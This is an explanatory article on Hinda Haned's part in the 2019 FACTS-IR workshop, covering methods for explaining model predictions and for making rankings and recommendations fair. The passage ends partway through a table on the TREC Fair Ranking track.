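# Hinda Haned and the 2019 FACTS-IR Workshop on Responsible Search and Recommendation

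## The workshop, its report and Haned's part in them

FACTS-IR was a one-day workshop on the social responsibilities of search engines and recommender systems. It took place in Paris on 25 July 2019 at SIGIR, the main research conference on search technology. The acronym stands for fairness, accountability, confidentiality, transparency and safety in information retrieval. The workshop's 24-page report, *FACTS-IR* (Olteanu, Garcia-Gathright et al., 2019), came out that December and sets out a research agenda for the five subjects. Hinda Haned, a data scientist who then worked for both the retailer Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam, is one of its 32 authors.

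Information retrieval (IR) is the study and design of systems that find, rank and recommend items. Its professional body is SIGIR, the Association for Computing Machinery's Special Interest Group on Information Retrieval, which has promoted research on search since 1963 and sponsors several conferences, including the SIGIR conference. The report appeared in the group's twice-yearly newsletter, *SIGIR Forum*. According to SIGIR's *Statement of purpose*, contributions to the newsletter are unrefereed working papers unless marked otherwise, and they do not represent the group's official position. The report is therefore best read as the considered opinion of a few dozen specialists.

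Responsible search and recommendation needed its own workshop because a ranking affects both the people who search and those who hope to appear in the results, such as job applicants, musicians, shopkeepers and news sites. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021), a later survey whose first author helped to organise the workshop, uses job search as a running example: people need good employment, employers need good candidates, and in many places the law regulates how the two may meet. If a recruiter searches a professional network for an accountant and reads only the first page of names, the candidates on page four lose the chance of an interview even though no one has rejected them.

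Ranking also differs from the yes-or-no decisions, such as granting a loan, that most research on algorithmic fairness had focused on. A lender can in principle approve every sound applicant, but moving one candidate up a results page moves another down. Ranking affects the people searching as well. Olteanu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust higher-ranked sources more, while the ranking may aim to keep users satisfied, possibly at the expense of giving them facts. That would serve users poorly when they have a medical or financial question.

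### Where the five pillars came from

The agenda had a predecessor in a 2018 meeting in Lorne, Australia, where sixty invited IR researchers, twenty from each of three regions of the world, discussed the direction of their field. It was the third such meeting, after 2004 and 2012, and is known as SWIRL, the Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne. Culpepper, Diaz and colleagues (2018) describe in *Research Frontiers in Information Retrieval* how the participants chose their topics. Six groups of ten brainstormed and pitched three ideas each. The participants then sorted the 18 ideas by similarity and voted to select eight topics. One of these was "FACT IR", which stood for fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency and did not include the S in FACTS-IR.

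Before the meeting at Lorne, the organisers asked invitees which topics mattered, and 15 named conversational search while 5 named responsible IR. Culpepper and colleagues still counted responsible IR among three subjects on which they saw a strong consensus. They urged the field to act before others acted for it, since European data protection law was already giving people rights to erasure and explanation.

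The SWIRL definitions fit into a sentence. A fair system avoids discriminating across people, an accountable one is reliable and can justify what it does, a confidential one does not reveal secrets, and a transparent one can explain why it returned its results. Two of the sixty researchers, Alexandra Olteanu and Maarten de Rijke, went on to organise FACTS-IR with two others. The workshop took over the four pillars, enlarged three of them and added safety. Olteanu and colleagues define the five as follows:

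- Fair IR avoids discrimination "across people and communities". What counts as fair has to fit the application, the problem and the domain, and most systems serve several parties whose interests differ, which makes fairness harder to achieve.
- Accountable IR can justify its recommendations or actions to users and other stakeholders, and is reliable at all times. This takes an understanding of what harm the system could do and who is most likely to suffer it, together with avenues of recourse and a process for redress.
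- Confidential IR reveals no secrets through its output or its actions. The main worry here is the large logs of user behaviour from which systems model their users, and which can leak information if operators handle them badly.
- Transparent IR can explain to users and other interested parties why and how it obtained its results. Third parties should also be able to monitor and probe the system to see whether it behaves as expected.
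- Safe IR resists manipulation by adversaries and does not expose users to undesirable, harmful content.

Accountability changed most between the two meetings. At Lorne, the questions under that heading were largely about accuracy, such as whether a search engine could guarantee a level of correctness or attach meaningful confidence levels to its answers. In Paris, it came to include who gets hurt and what they can do about it. Safety covers both harmful material reaching vulnerable people and spammers pushing pages up the rankings, though either can happen without the other.

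The pillars can also conflict. The SWIRL participants had warned that explanations disclose how a system works and may help adversaries, so more transparency could mean less of what the workshop later called safety. They also held that judgement must sometimes settle the balance, since it is responsible to be biased against unreliable sources. All five definitions state aims without giving a measurement or threshold, so nobody could determine from the definition alone whether a search engine is fair. Part of the afternoon's work in Paris was to begin to address this lack.

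### How the day worked

The organisers said in advance on the workshop's website, FACTS-IR (2019), that the event would not be a mini-conference and that participants would have to work. The morning had five invited talks of fifteen minutes and six papers of ten minutes each. Most submissions concerned transparency or accountability, so the organisers invited speakers to cover the other topics. Three of the six accepted papers were about transparency. All three had authors from the University of Amsterdam, and Haned co-authored two. No accepted paper dealt with safety, and that slot went to a talk on ethics by Pierre-Nicolas Schwab of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF.

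For the afternoon the organisers had drafted a list of sub-topics under each pillar. They asked the participants for comments, which produced one addition, on data biases in sensitive information, and the list then stood at fourteen. Participants voted and volunteered, first come, first served, and split into groups of three to six. Every group had the same six questions to answer about its topic:

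1. Which topic is it, and what does it cover?
2. Why does it matter?
3. How is it relevant to IR?
4. What are the main research questions?
5. What are the key challenges and obstacles?
6. What impact will the work have, and on whom?

The groups worked from half past one until three, then had another twenty minutes after a break to wrap up before a fifty-minute general discussion. Each topic got less than two hours of group work, which probably explains why so much of the published agenda consists of questions. The report's chapters closely follow the six questions, so a reader looking for the obstacles to transparency, for instance, can go straight to that heading.

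Seven groups formed, covering eight of the fourteen sub-topics. One group merged two sub-topics about harm, one from the accountability list and one from the safety list.

| Pillar | Sub-topics a group worked on | Sub-topics left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Metrics and definitions; building fair systems | Auditing systems for fairness |
| Accountability | Understanding harms and their impact (merged) | Building auditable systems; recourse and redress |
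| Confidentiality | Information leakage scenarios; data biases in sensitive information | Building confidential systems |
| Transparency | Building transparent systems; dimensions of transparency | None |
| Safety | Limiting exposure to harmful content (merged) | Resilience to manipulation; building safe systems |

Transparency is the only pillar that the groups covered in full. No group was devoted to auditing, which would let outsiders detect a misbehaving system, or to redress for people harmed by one, although the workshop's own definition of accountability includes redress. There was also no group on resistance to manipulation, the first half of the definition of safety.

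The participants may still have thought these subjects important. There were seven groups of three to six people, so between 21 and 42 participants, and each could join only one group, based on their preferences that day. The report also mentions some of the missing subjects briefly. The group on building transparent systems expected transparency to make systems auditable, and the group on data biases noted that an audit may require the very data on gender or race that a company is supposed to protect. But the lack of a developed chapter on either auditing or redress is a real gap in an agenda meant to guide researchers and inform funders.

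### What Haned did, and who she was in 2019

Olteanu, then at Microsoft Research, Jean Garcia-Gathright of Spotify, de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam and Michael Ekstrand of Boise State University organised the workshop and edited both its report and the collected papers, *Proceedings of FACTS-IR 2019* (2019). Haned was one of 28 members of the programme committee, which chose the submissions to accept. She also co-wrote two of the six accepted papers. One, with Ana Lucic and de Rijke, is about explaining the predictions of models that combine many decision trees; the other, with Ilse van der Linden and Evangelos Kanoulas, is about using explanations of single predictions together to explain a whole model. Committee members in computer science often submit papers to the meetings they review for, and de Rijke, an organiser, also co-wrote two of the six.

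Haned's third role was as a named author of the report. The title page lists all 32 authors and participants alphabetically by first name, with Haned between Graham McDonald and Iadh Ounis, so the order doesn't show how much anyone contributed. Olteanu and colleagues do not state who sat in which group or who drafted which chapter, so no passage can be credited to Haned alone. Given her two papers, she probably contributed to the chapters on transparency, but that is a guess.

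After completing a doctorate in applied statistics at the University of Lyon in 2010, Haned spent five years at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where she developed statistical models and open-source software for interpreting complex DNA profiles. She joined Ahold Delhaize as lead data scientist in 2015 and became principal scientist there in 2018. On 24 September 2018 the University of Amsterdam (2018) announced her appointment as professor by special appointment of data science, in a chair established on behalf of the Béta Plus Foundation. When Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab launched in December 2020, Silicon Canals reported that she was one of its three co-directors. By about September 2023, Bruegel's *Hinda Haned* also listed her as founder of Owls & Arrows, a data science consultancy that audits algorithms.

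In its notice, published ten months before the Paris workshop, the University of Amsterdam described Haned's task as developing methods for responsible data science. The university said that designers should prevent hidden bias in training data from making an algorithm's outcomes inaccurate or unfair for a group, and that the outputs should be explainable both to the people who use them to make decisions and to the people those decisions affect. These aims correspond to two of the workshop's pillars, fairness and transparency.

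Haned gave her inaugural lecture on 16 October 2019, after the workshop and before the report came out. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, *Inaugural lecture Hinda Haned* (2019), she argued that the way to tackle the practical problems of responsible data science is to put end users (citizens, customers, doctors and policy makers) at the centre of the process. In her slides, *Fair, Transparent and Accountable Data Science* (2019), she poses three research questions: how to provide clear and actionable explanations, how to avoid biased and unfair conclusions, and how to evaluate potential harms and enable recourse. These questions closely resemble the workshop's wording on transparency, fairness and accountability. The resemblance does not show that the wording was hers, since the SWIRL participants were already asking in 2018 how to avoid "unfair" conclusions, even ones that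 appear true.

Haned called fairness "a political construct: someone decides". She gave the example of a classifier that gives a favourable outcome to 80% of one group and 20% of another. Statistical parity requires both groups to have the same probability of a favourable prediction, and bringing both to 50% would satisfy it. Haned then asked what drawbacks the intervention has. This is hard to answer in practice because an organisation often does not know who belongs to which group, cannot observe how its decisions turned out, and does not monitor the effects of the correction over time. The slides have no comparable worked example for the third question, on harm and recourse, and instead describe plans for research in aviation, forensic science and civic projects.

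The clearest case for starting from end users came from retail. A simple model forecast the next week's sales from past transactions, and data scientists proposed replacing it with more complex models that used over forty inputs. Forecasting performance improved, but users saw a black box with counter-intuitive results. They wanted to know whether they could trust a forecast, when it would fail and how they could change the outcome. On the last question, Haned gave the example that if the model predicts 5,000 transactions and the business wants fewer than 4,000, the business could stop offering free delivery at the weekend. A manager planning next week's deliveries could act on that answer, though it might be of little use to an engineer debugging the model. In support, Haned cited the AI researcher Tim Miller and his co-authors, who complained that most people in their field were building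 explanations for themselves and not for the intended users.

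## Transparency and Haned's work on explaining models

Two groups in Paris worked on transparency. The group on building transparent systems wanted researchers to decide first what transparency is for. In some applications people need to be able to change an outcome, and in others they only want to know the reason for it. A job applicant whom recruiters never see could use advice on what to change, whereas a reader may wonder why a news site recommended an article. The group on the dimensions of transparency asked for agreed definitions and criteria, though it did not expect a single approach to fit every use.

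Both groups wanted ways to tell whether an attempt at transparency has worked. Olteanu and colleagues call for intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation without defining the terms. Intrinsic evaluation usually examines the explanation itself, for instance whether it matches what the model does, while extrinsic evaluation examines whether it helps anyone. They also call for metrics, partly so that researchers can reproduce each other's results, and for experiments with users. The agenda's eleven open questions include which explanations best promote trust and how their presentation affects users.

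The groups expected several obstacles. Requiring genuine transparency might rule out some methods, such as neural networks, and make systems slower and less accurate. Users might then trust them less, although the group on building had proposed transparency as a remedy for public distrust. Companies also have little incentive to reveal how their systems work if doing so hurts their business, so the group suggested looking for forms of transparency that would also benefit companies.

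Explanations can also reveal personal data. If a shop explains a recommendation by listing a customer's earlier purchases, anyone who shares the account can see them. Olteanu and colleagues warn that some explanations may conflict with the right to be forgotten, under which people can have data about themselves erased. In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis that Haned co-supervised, Lučić (2022) plays down the conflict, arguing that confidentiality typically protects the people in the training data, while transparency concerns the model and the process behind it. That distinction holds for explanations that state a rule or a threshold, but not for those that point to the training examples behind a prediction, a type Lučić also lists, because such an example may be another person's record.

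### From single predictions to a whole model

Haned's two workshop papers cover one part of this agenda, the algorithms that generate explanations. Both are about explaining classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and neither covers rankings. They still matter for search because many systems predict whether a document is relevant before ranking it.

One of the papers concerns the gap between local explanations, which account for a single prediction, and global explanations, which describe how a model behaves over all its inputs. Local explanations are easier to get right because they only have to hold near one input. But someone who has read ten of them cannot know whether the model handles an eleventh case the same way.

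The paper builds on LIME, a method from 2016 that explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near that input. To explain why a model classed a review as positive, LIME makes many copies of the review with random words missing and collects the model's prediction for each. It then chooses the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the complex model's output for the altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows, and σ sets how fast. The linear model's coefficient for a word is the word's attribution, an estimate of how strongly it pushed the prediction up or down.

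In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025. They also list its recurring faults: repeated runs on the same input can produce different explanations, and the linear model may misrepresent the complex model it is meant to explain. Any global explanation built from LIME's attributions inherits these faults.

LIME's inventors had already combined attributions into a global score, which they used to pick a few varied examples to show to a user. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested whether this score reflects what matters to the model overall, and proposed two alternatives. With W(i,j) as the attribution of word j in text i, the three scores are:

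- **LIME importance:** L(j) = √( Σᵢ |W(i,j)| ). Every occurrence adds to the score, so common words can accumulate a high total from tiny attributions.
- **Average importance:** A(j) = Σᵢ |W(i,j)| / n(j), where n(j) is the number of texts in which the word has a non-zero attribution. This removes the advantage of common words, but assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs.
- **Homogeneity-weighted importance:** S(j) = [1 − (H(j) − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)] · L(j). Here H(j) is the entropy of the word's importance across classes, a measure of how evenly it is spread, and Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropy of any word.

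Van der Linden and colleagues calculate the entropy of a word j from its LIME importance for each class c that the model predicts. They divide each importance by the sum over all classes to get shares p(c,j), and the entropy is H(j) = −Σ p(c,j) log p(c,j). A word that matters for only one class has an entropy of zero and keeps its full LIME importance. The word whose importance is spread most evenly across the classes gets a score of zero.

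A made-up example with two classes of review shows how much the choice matters. Suppose "the" has an attribution of 0.01 in each of 100 texts, split evenly between the classes, and "excellent" has an attribution of 0.4 in each of two positive texts.

| Word | LIME importance | Average importance | Homogeneity-weighted importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | √(100 × 0.01) = 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 × 1.00 = 0 |
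| "excellent" | √(2 × 0.4) = 0.89 | 0.40 | 1 × 0.89 = 0.89 |

LIME importance puts "the" first, and both alternatives reverse the order.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared the scores on two neural networks. One labelled sentences as positive or negative, using a set of 3,000 from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The other sorted posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages on 20 subjects. They removed words from each test text in the order of the global ranking, up to 20 per sentence and 50 per post, and after each removal measured how far the model's probability for its original answer had fallen. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall steeply with the first few removals.

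Removing words by LIME importance was barely better than removing them at random, and no better for the first few words. Both alternatives did clearly better, with the average slightly ahead on the sentences and the homogeneity-weighted score ahead by more on the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains this difference. Evidence against one of two classes is evidence for the other, but with twenty classes, a word that is decisive for hockey may also appear in medical posts, where it hardly counts, and those occurrences lower its average.

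The experiment covers only two models and one local explanation method, and texts with missing words differ from the models' training texts. Still, it shows that the formula for combining local explanations can change which features seem important. The three researchers intended to follow the experiment with a user study.

In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined the global feature rankings in SHAP, a popular tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. By default, SHAP averages the size of a feature's attributions over all the training data, which can hide outliers and small groups of people. In a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, capital gains ranked third by this average but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Working hours had a much lower average (0.43 against 0.73) but made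 the top three for 34%.

Okeson and colleagues then showed seven machine-learning developers four rankings of the same model, each from a different statistic. The developers became less sure they understood the model. The researchers counted this as a success because a single ranking had made the developers overconfident. Several developers also doubted they would have time to compare four rankings at work.

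More recent work tends to avoid adding up scores. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts from a large set of simple local models and keeps a few that together imitate the complex model. It repeatedly adds whichever local model improves the set most. When the aim is to cover as many data points as possible, this procedure guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable coverage. On several of the twelve data sets tested, five local models matched the complex model about as well as the full set of 500 did. A reader gets five small models, each valid for some of the data, and doesn't have to compare attributions across unrelated texts. For a new case, however, someone still has to decide which of the five applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the one that belongs to the most similar training example.

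### What would have changed the prediction

In Haned's other workshop paper, *Explaining Predictions from Tree-based Boosting Ensembles*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) aimed to produce counterfactual explanations for tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would change the model's prediction, such as the extra income that would have got someone a loan. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds €30,000, until it reaches a leaf with a prediction. A random forest trains its trees independently and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting trains them one after another, with each new tree focusing on the mistakes of the earlier ones.

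The authors set themselves a three-part agenda. They wanted to explain individual predictions, to let users change a prediction on the basis of its explanation, and to test the effect on users' trust. For the explanations they started from feature tweaking, a method that Gabriele Tolomei and three colleagues had published for random forests in 2017. It turns a negative prediction into a positive one as follows:

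1. Find every tree in the forest that votes "no" on the input.
2. In each of those trees, list the paths that end in a "yes".
3. For each path, make a copy of the input and change only the features that fail a test on the path, moving each one just past its threshold by a small amount ε.
4. Run each copy through the whole forest and keep those that now get a "yes".
5. Choose the copy closest to the original. The difference between the two is the explanation.

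Suppose one tree approves anyone who earns more than €30,000 and owes at most €5,000. For an applicant who earns €28,000 and owes €4,000, feature tweaking raises the income to just over €30,000 and leaves the debts unchanged. This changes that tree's decision, but the other trees may still outvote it, which is why the fourth step is needed.

Lucic and colleagues saw two problems with using this method for boosting. Trying every positive path in every negative tree takes a lot of computing. More fundamentally, the method does not work for gradient boosting, the widely used variant they ultimately wanted to explain, because each new tree predicts a numerical correction to the trees before it and so has no "yes" leaves to list.

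They therefore began with adaptive boosting, where the trees still predict the original labels and each tree's vote has a weight:

α = log((1 − err) / err) + log(K − 1)

Here err is the tree's error rate and K is the number of classes, since the formula comes from a version of adaptive boosting for several classes. The paper also uses K for the number of trees. With two classes, the last term is log 1, or zero, so a tree that is wrong 30% of the time has a weight of 0.85, and one that is wrong 45% of the time has a weight of 0.20. Reading K as 100 trees would add 4.6 to both weights and almost erase the relative difference.

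Their plan relied on that difference. They trained ensembles of 100 trees on two data sets, one of census records and one of home-equity credit lines, and found that the early trees had the highest weights. They proposed to search only those trees because the other weights were small. This does not quite follow, because small weights add up. For example, 85 trees with a weight of 0.2 together outweigh 15 trees with a weight of 1. The four-page paper described work in progress. It did not test the shortened search, and its user study with master's students was still being planned.

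By the end of 2019, *FOCUS*, which Lucic and Haned wrote with Harrie Oosterhuis and de Rijke, had replaced listing paths with gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps by following a slope. The quantity to minimise has two parts: a penalty that applies as long as the prediction stays the same, and the distance from the original input multiplied by a constant β. But a decision tree has no slope to follow, because its output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps.

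FOCUS therefore works with a smoothed copy of the model. It replaces each test of whether a feature x exceeds a threshold θ with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x − θ)))

With σ = 1, a feature two units below the threshold passes the test to a degree of 0.12, and a feature one unit below passes to a degree of 0.27, so the result now changes gradually as the feature nears the threshold. The softmax, also a smooth function, replaces the final step of picking the class with the most votes. A larger σ makes the copy more accurate but flattens the slope away from the thresholds. FOCUS checks every candidate against the original model, so errors in the smoothed copy cannot produce a false counterfactual.

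Lucic and Haned compared FOCUS with feature tweaking in 36 settings, combining four data sets, three types of model and three distance measures. The counterfactuals from FOCUS were significantly closer to the original inputs on average in 20 settings and significantly further away in 8, with no significant difference in the other 8. Six of the 8 settings where FOCUS did worse used single decision trees, where feature tweaking has to flip only one tree and so has little room for error. On adaptive boosting, FOCUS did better in 10 of 12 settings and worse in none. It also found a counterfactual for every input, which feature tweaking did not. The experiments did not include gradient boosting, the workshop paper's original aim, although the smoothing should in principle work for any model made of trees.

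A change that is close to the original input may still be infeasible. In one example, FOCUS generated a counterfactual in which a rejected loan applicant raised a credit score by 62 points and cut the use of available credit by 58. Lucic and Haned acknowledge that this does not show anyone how to raise the score. They argue that the person affected, not the developer, should decide which changes are realistic, and they offer counterfactuals as a "menu of options". Like the workshop paper, this one left the user study for later. It appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2022. According to Lucic's thesis, Lucic and Oosterhuis designed the method, and all four authors contributed to the writing.

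### A test with retail staff and researchers

Haned and her co-authors tested explanations on people in a separate project at Ahold Delhaize, whose analysts were wary of complex sales forecasts. For *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) trained a gradient boosting model on 45 features of the company's stores. They wanted to explain the model's large errors, which made up about 4% of its forecasts.

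LIME was little help because it picked out much the same features whether a forecast was good or bad. The researchers' method starts with the five features that LIME ranks highest for a bad forecast. It tries random values from each feature's usual range and keeps those that would have made the error acceptably small. The feature's "reasonable range" is the average of these values, plus or minus one standard deviation. In one example, a store had 9,628 contract hours, while the reasonable range was 4,140 to 6,565. The explanation also shows whether predicted sales rise or fall with each feature.

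These explanations are available only once the actual sales are known. They would also work poorly as warnings, because all five features fell outside their ranges in 48% of large errors but also in 24% of reasonable forecasts. Since large errors are rare, roughly twelve out of thirteen forecasts with all five features out of range were reasonable.

The study had 75 participants from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam, of whom 44 saw explanations and 31 did not. Those who saw explanations answered 81.1% of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly. On two questions, they had to say whether a forecast would have a large error. Each was answered correctly by 84.1% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the third, they had to say how to change the inputs to get a reasonable forecast, and 75.0% succeeded. The control group did not get these questions because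 people without explanations had found them confusing in a trial run. The results therefore show that people could use the explanations, but not how much the explanations improved their answers.

People who had seen explanations agreed significantly more than those who had not that they understood why the model makes large errors. The explanations had no significant effect on whether people trusted the model, thought its outputs were mostly reasonable or would support using it. Among those who saw explanations, the company's staff were more reserved than the university researchers, and most of the staff were neutral on trust.

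This result counts against the hope expressed in Paris that transparency would repair distrust. However, the study was small, and Lucic and colleagues recruited the two groups at different times and had no other explanation method to compare with theirs. More trust would not necessarily have been a better result, because someone who learns why a model fails may reasonably decide not to trust it with unusual stores.

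### What the field still lacked in 2025

Six years after FACTS-IR, SIGIR 2025 in Padua hosted the first edition of a workshop on explainability in IR. In *Report on the Workshop on Explainability in Information Retrieval (WExIR)*, Heuss, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a field that still had no clear definitions covering its different tasks and types of explanation. Researchers evaluated each type differently, which made results hard to compare. The participants proposed a shared taxonomy, benchmark data sets and a common task for testing methods. They also wanted evaluations to separate faithfulness (whether an explanation matches the model) from plausibility (whether it is useful to people). Much of this was already on the agenda at FACTS-IR in 2019.

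The systems had changed in the meantime. Several contributions in Padua dealt with systems that retrieve documents and then generate an answer. Some researchers were also using language models to write the explanations, which may therefore be made up. Heuss and colleagues note that replacing ranked lists with AI-generated summaries can reduce transparency.

Few working search systems offered explanations, and users seldom seemed to look at the ones that existed. The participants suggested that suitable software was lacking, that the novelty wears off, or that the explanations give people nothing to act on. They still thought explanations were worth providing for high-stakes uses and for the rare occasions when a result surprises the user.

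## Fairness in rankings and recommendations

People may understand exactly how a system ranked a list and still find the ranking unfair. A company that wants to guarantee fairness has to measure it, which requires a definition. The workshop's group on fairness metrics nevertheless rejected a single definition for every case. In their published chapter, Olteanu and colleagues write that what counts as fair depends on the domain, the time and the stakeholder.

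To illustrate the role of domain, the group contrasted elections with science. During an election it may be fair to give every party an equal chance to present its programme, whereas for a scientific theory it may be fair always to show the newest version first. The contrast shows that equal space is not a universal rule, since nobody wants an outdated theory to get as much space as its replacement. It is weaker evidence that the two domains need different concepts of fairness, because the principle that attention should match merit covers both if all parties count as equally deserving and outdated theories as hardly deserving at all. The disagreement is then about who deserves what, which no formula can settle.

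Time matters because moral standards change, and because a policy such as a quota for a group that suffered discrimination may need to change as the situation does. The group illustrated the role of stakeholders with an online shop. Shoppers want the best products at the lowest price, the owner wants to sell whatever has the highest margin, and each producer wants to outsell the competition. These conflicts are more about interests than about ideas of fairness. Fairness becomes the issue when, for instance, the shop ranks its own brand above a better rival product and the rival's maker objects.

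Any fairness measure also has to specify whom it protects. In their survey, Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish fairness to consumers, who use the system, from fairness to providers, whose items or profiles appear in the results. A job site is unfair to consumers if it shows women worse-paid vacancies than equally qualified men, and a recruiting tool is unfair to providers if it ranks women below equally qualified men. Both kinds of fairness can apply to groups or to individuals. Group fairness compares how a system treats different groups overall, such as women and men, while individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, whatever group they belong to.

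### Sharing out attention

Much of the work on fairness to providers concerns exposure, the share of users' attention that an item receives because of its place in a ranking. A common estimate gives each place a weight of 1/log₂(rank + 1). Suppose four items are almost equally relevant, with two from group A just ahead of two from group B:

| Rank | Group | Relevance | Exposure | Average exposure if the groups swap places on every second query |
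|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 3 | B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Group A gets 1.63 of the 2.56 total exposure, or about 64%, although its mean relevance is only 0.02 higher. Swapping the groups on every second query gives each of them 50%. If usefulness is relevance multiplied by exposure, the swap makes the results about 0.3% less useful to searchers on average. But the swap is unfair to individual items. The item with a relevance of 0.81 now gets less exposure than the one with 0.80, because it always comes second within its group. Rotating all four items through all four places would fix this.

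The example simplifies one in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018), where three male applicants narrowly outrank three female ones. With the same weights, the women get about 45% less exposure than the men for a difference of 0.03 in relevance. (The paper gives 30%, which is roughly the gap in percentage points.) Singh and Joachims propose randomising the order. An algorithm chooses how likely each item is to appear at each rank, making the results as useful to searchers as a fairness constraint allows, and the system draws its rankings from those probabilities.

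Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, worked with individuals instead. They require each person's total attention over many rankings to be proportional to that person's total relevance, and measure unfairness as Σ|Aᵢ − Rᵢ|, the sum of the gaps between the two. For each new query, their method picks the order that most reduces the gaps while keeping the ranking's quality above a chosen fraction of the original. For a list of election candidates on an information site, they recommend equal attention regardless of relevance, which matches the workshop's example of the parties.

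Both methods take the relevance scores as given. Singh and Joachims concede that a small lead in these scores may come from a few prejudiced employers, a problem they do not address. The weights are only estimates of attention. According to *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022), items that stand out visually can draw more attention than their position predicts.

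### Why ranking is harder than classification

The group on building fair systems explained why researchers could not simply apply methods from classifiers to recommenders. A recommender learns mostly from what users did with earlier recommendations. Users react to only a tiny fraction of a large catalogue, and if the old system never showed an item, a new system has no clicks to learn from, even if people would like the item. Test data from the old system also lack clicks on these items.

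Large systems also chain several models. One may select a few hundred candidates and another may rank them, so making the second model fair cannot help an item that the first left out. Finally, developers often do not know sensitive attributes, such as gender or race, that may lead to unfair treatment. They sometimes have this information for training data, but more rarely while the system is serving users.

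This affects where developers can intervene:

- **Before training**, they can change the data or how the data represent people and items. This leaves the model's design alone, but the finished ranking may still be unfair, especially if later models reorder it.
- **During training**, they can change the model or penalise unfairness in the quantity it minimises. They need group labels for some of the training examples but not for every item in use.
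- **After training**, they can reorder the results, as in the methods of Singh and Joachims and of Biega and colleagues. The model stays as it is, but group fairness then requires labels for the items the system is about to show.

Olteanu and colleagues left open which is best. They added that the interface also affects fairness, and that a system that makes repeated recommendations can make up later for an item it neglected earlier.

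### Google's pairwise method

In one of the workshop's papers, *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) addressed fairness while training a large, unnamed Google recommender that was already in use. They knew the group membership of only a small percentage of items, so they could not reorder the results instead.

Their metric, pairwise accuracy, is the probability that a clicked item ranks above a relevant unclicked item. A system is fair if this probability is the same for both groups of items. The comparison includes only clicks that led to similar engagement afterwards, such as time spent or a purchase, because the metric could otherwise reward clickbait.

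An overall accuracy figure can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a user clicks A1 in the ranking A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and B1 in the ranking A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Both clicked items rank above two of the five others. But A1 ranks above two of the three group B items, while B1 ranks above none of the group A items. Beutel and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups.

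To avoid learning preferences from the old system's choices, they ran an experiment on a small share of queries. They picked two relevant items at random, showed them in second and third place in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. They used half of these pairs for training and half for evaluation.

Accurate click predictions do not guarantee pairwise fairness. Suppose users click 10% of group A's items and 8% of group B's, and a model predicts exactly those rates for every item. Its predictions are right on average for each group, yet it ranks every A above every B, including the Bs that users want. Beutel and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the usual prediction error:

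error + |Corr(M, G)|, with M = (g − g′)(y − y′) and G = (s − s′)(y − y′)

Here g and g′ are the model's ranking scores for the two items in a pair, y and y′ are 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and s and s′ are 0 or 1 depending on each item's group. M is the margin by which the clicked item outscores the other, and G indicates the clicked item's group. If the margins tend to be larger for one group, M and G correlate and the penalty rises. The method does not guarantee fairness, but it works with an ordinary model that scores items one at a time.

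The researchers applied it to a sensitive subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. The table shows how much higher pairwise accuracy was for all other items than for this subgroup.

| Pairs compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Within one group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The penalty nearly closed the gap it targeted. Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy for the other items, but overall engagement stayed about the same in most live experiments. The subgroup's small size makes that less surprising. The gap within groups remained, but it disappeared when the researchers excluded pairs of very similar items.

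The original model had given the subgroup about as much exposure as its click rate warranted, so it was already fair by a standard close to that of Biega and colleagues. But it was clearly unfair by the pairwise standard, and correcting this meant showing the subgroup more often than users' clicks alone would justify. This supports the workshop's claim about definitions better than the examples of parties and shops do, because the same system was fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another.

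### Four years of shared tests

The workshop's agenda called for test collections built on real uses. TREC, an annual evaluation conference run by the US standards agency NIST, started a Fair Ranking track the same year, so the track did not result from the agenda. But three of the report's authors, Ekstrand, Asia Biega and Graham McDonald, co-wrote overviews of the track's rounds.

| Year | Task | Groups | Fairness measure |
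|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Reorder academic abstracts | Authors, by their country's economy and by how often others cite them | Gap between share of exposure and share of relevance |
| 2020 | Reorder or find academic papers | Authors, by their country's economy | Gap between actual and ideal exposure over 100 repeats of a query |
| 2021 | Find Wikipedia articles for editors to improve | Location and gender of the article's subject | Match between exposure and a target mix |
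| 2022 | As in 2021 | Nine categories combined | As in 2021 |

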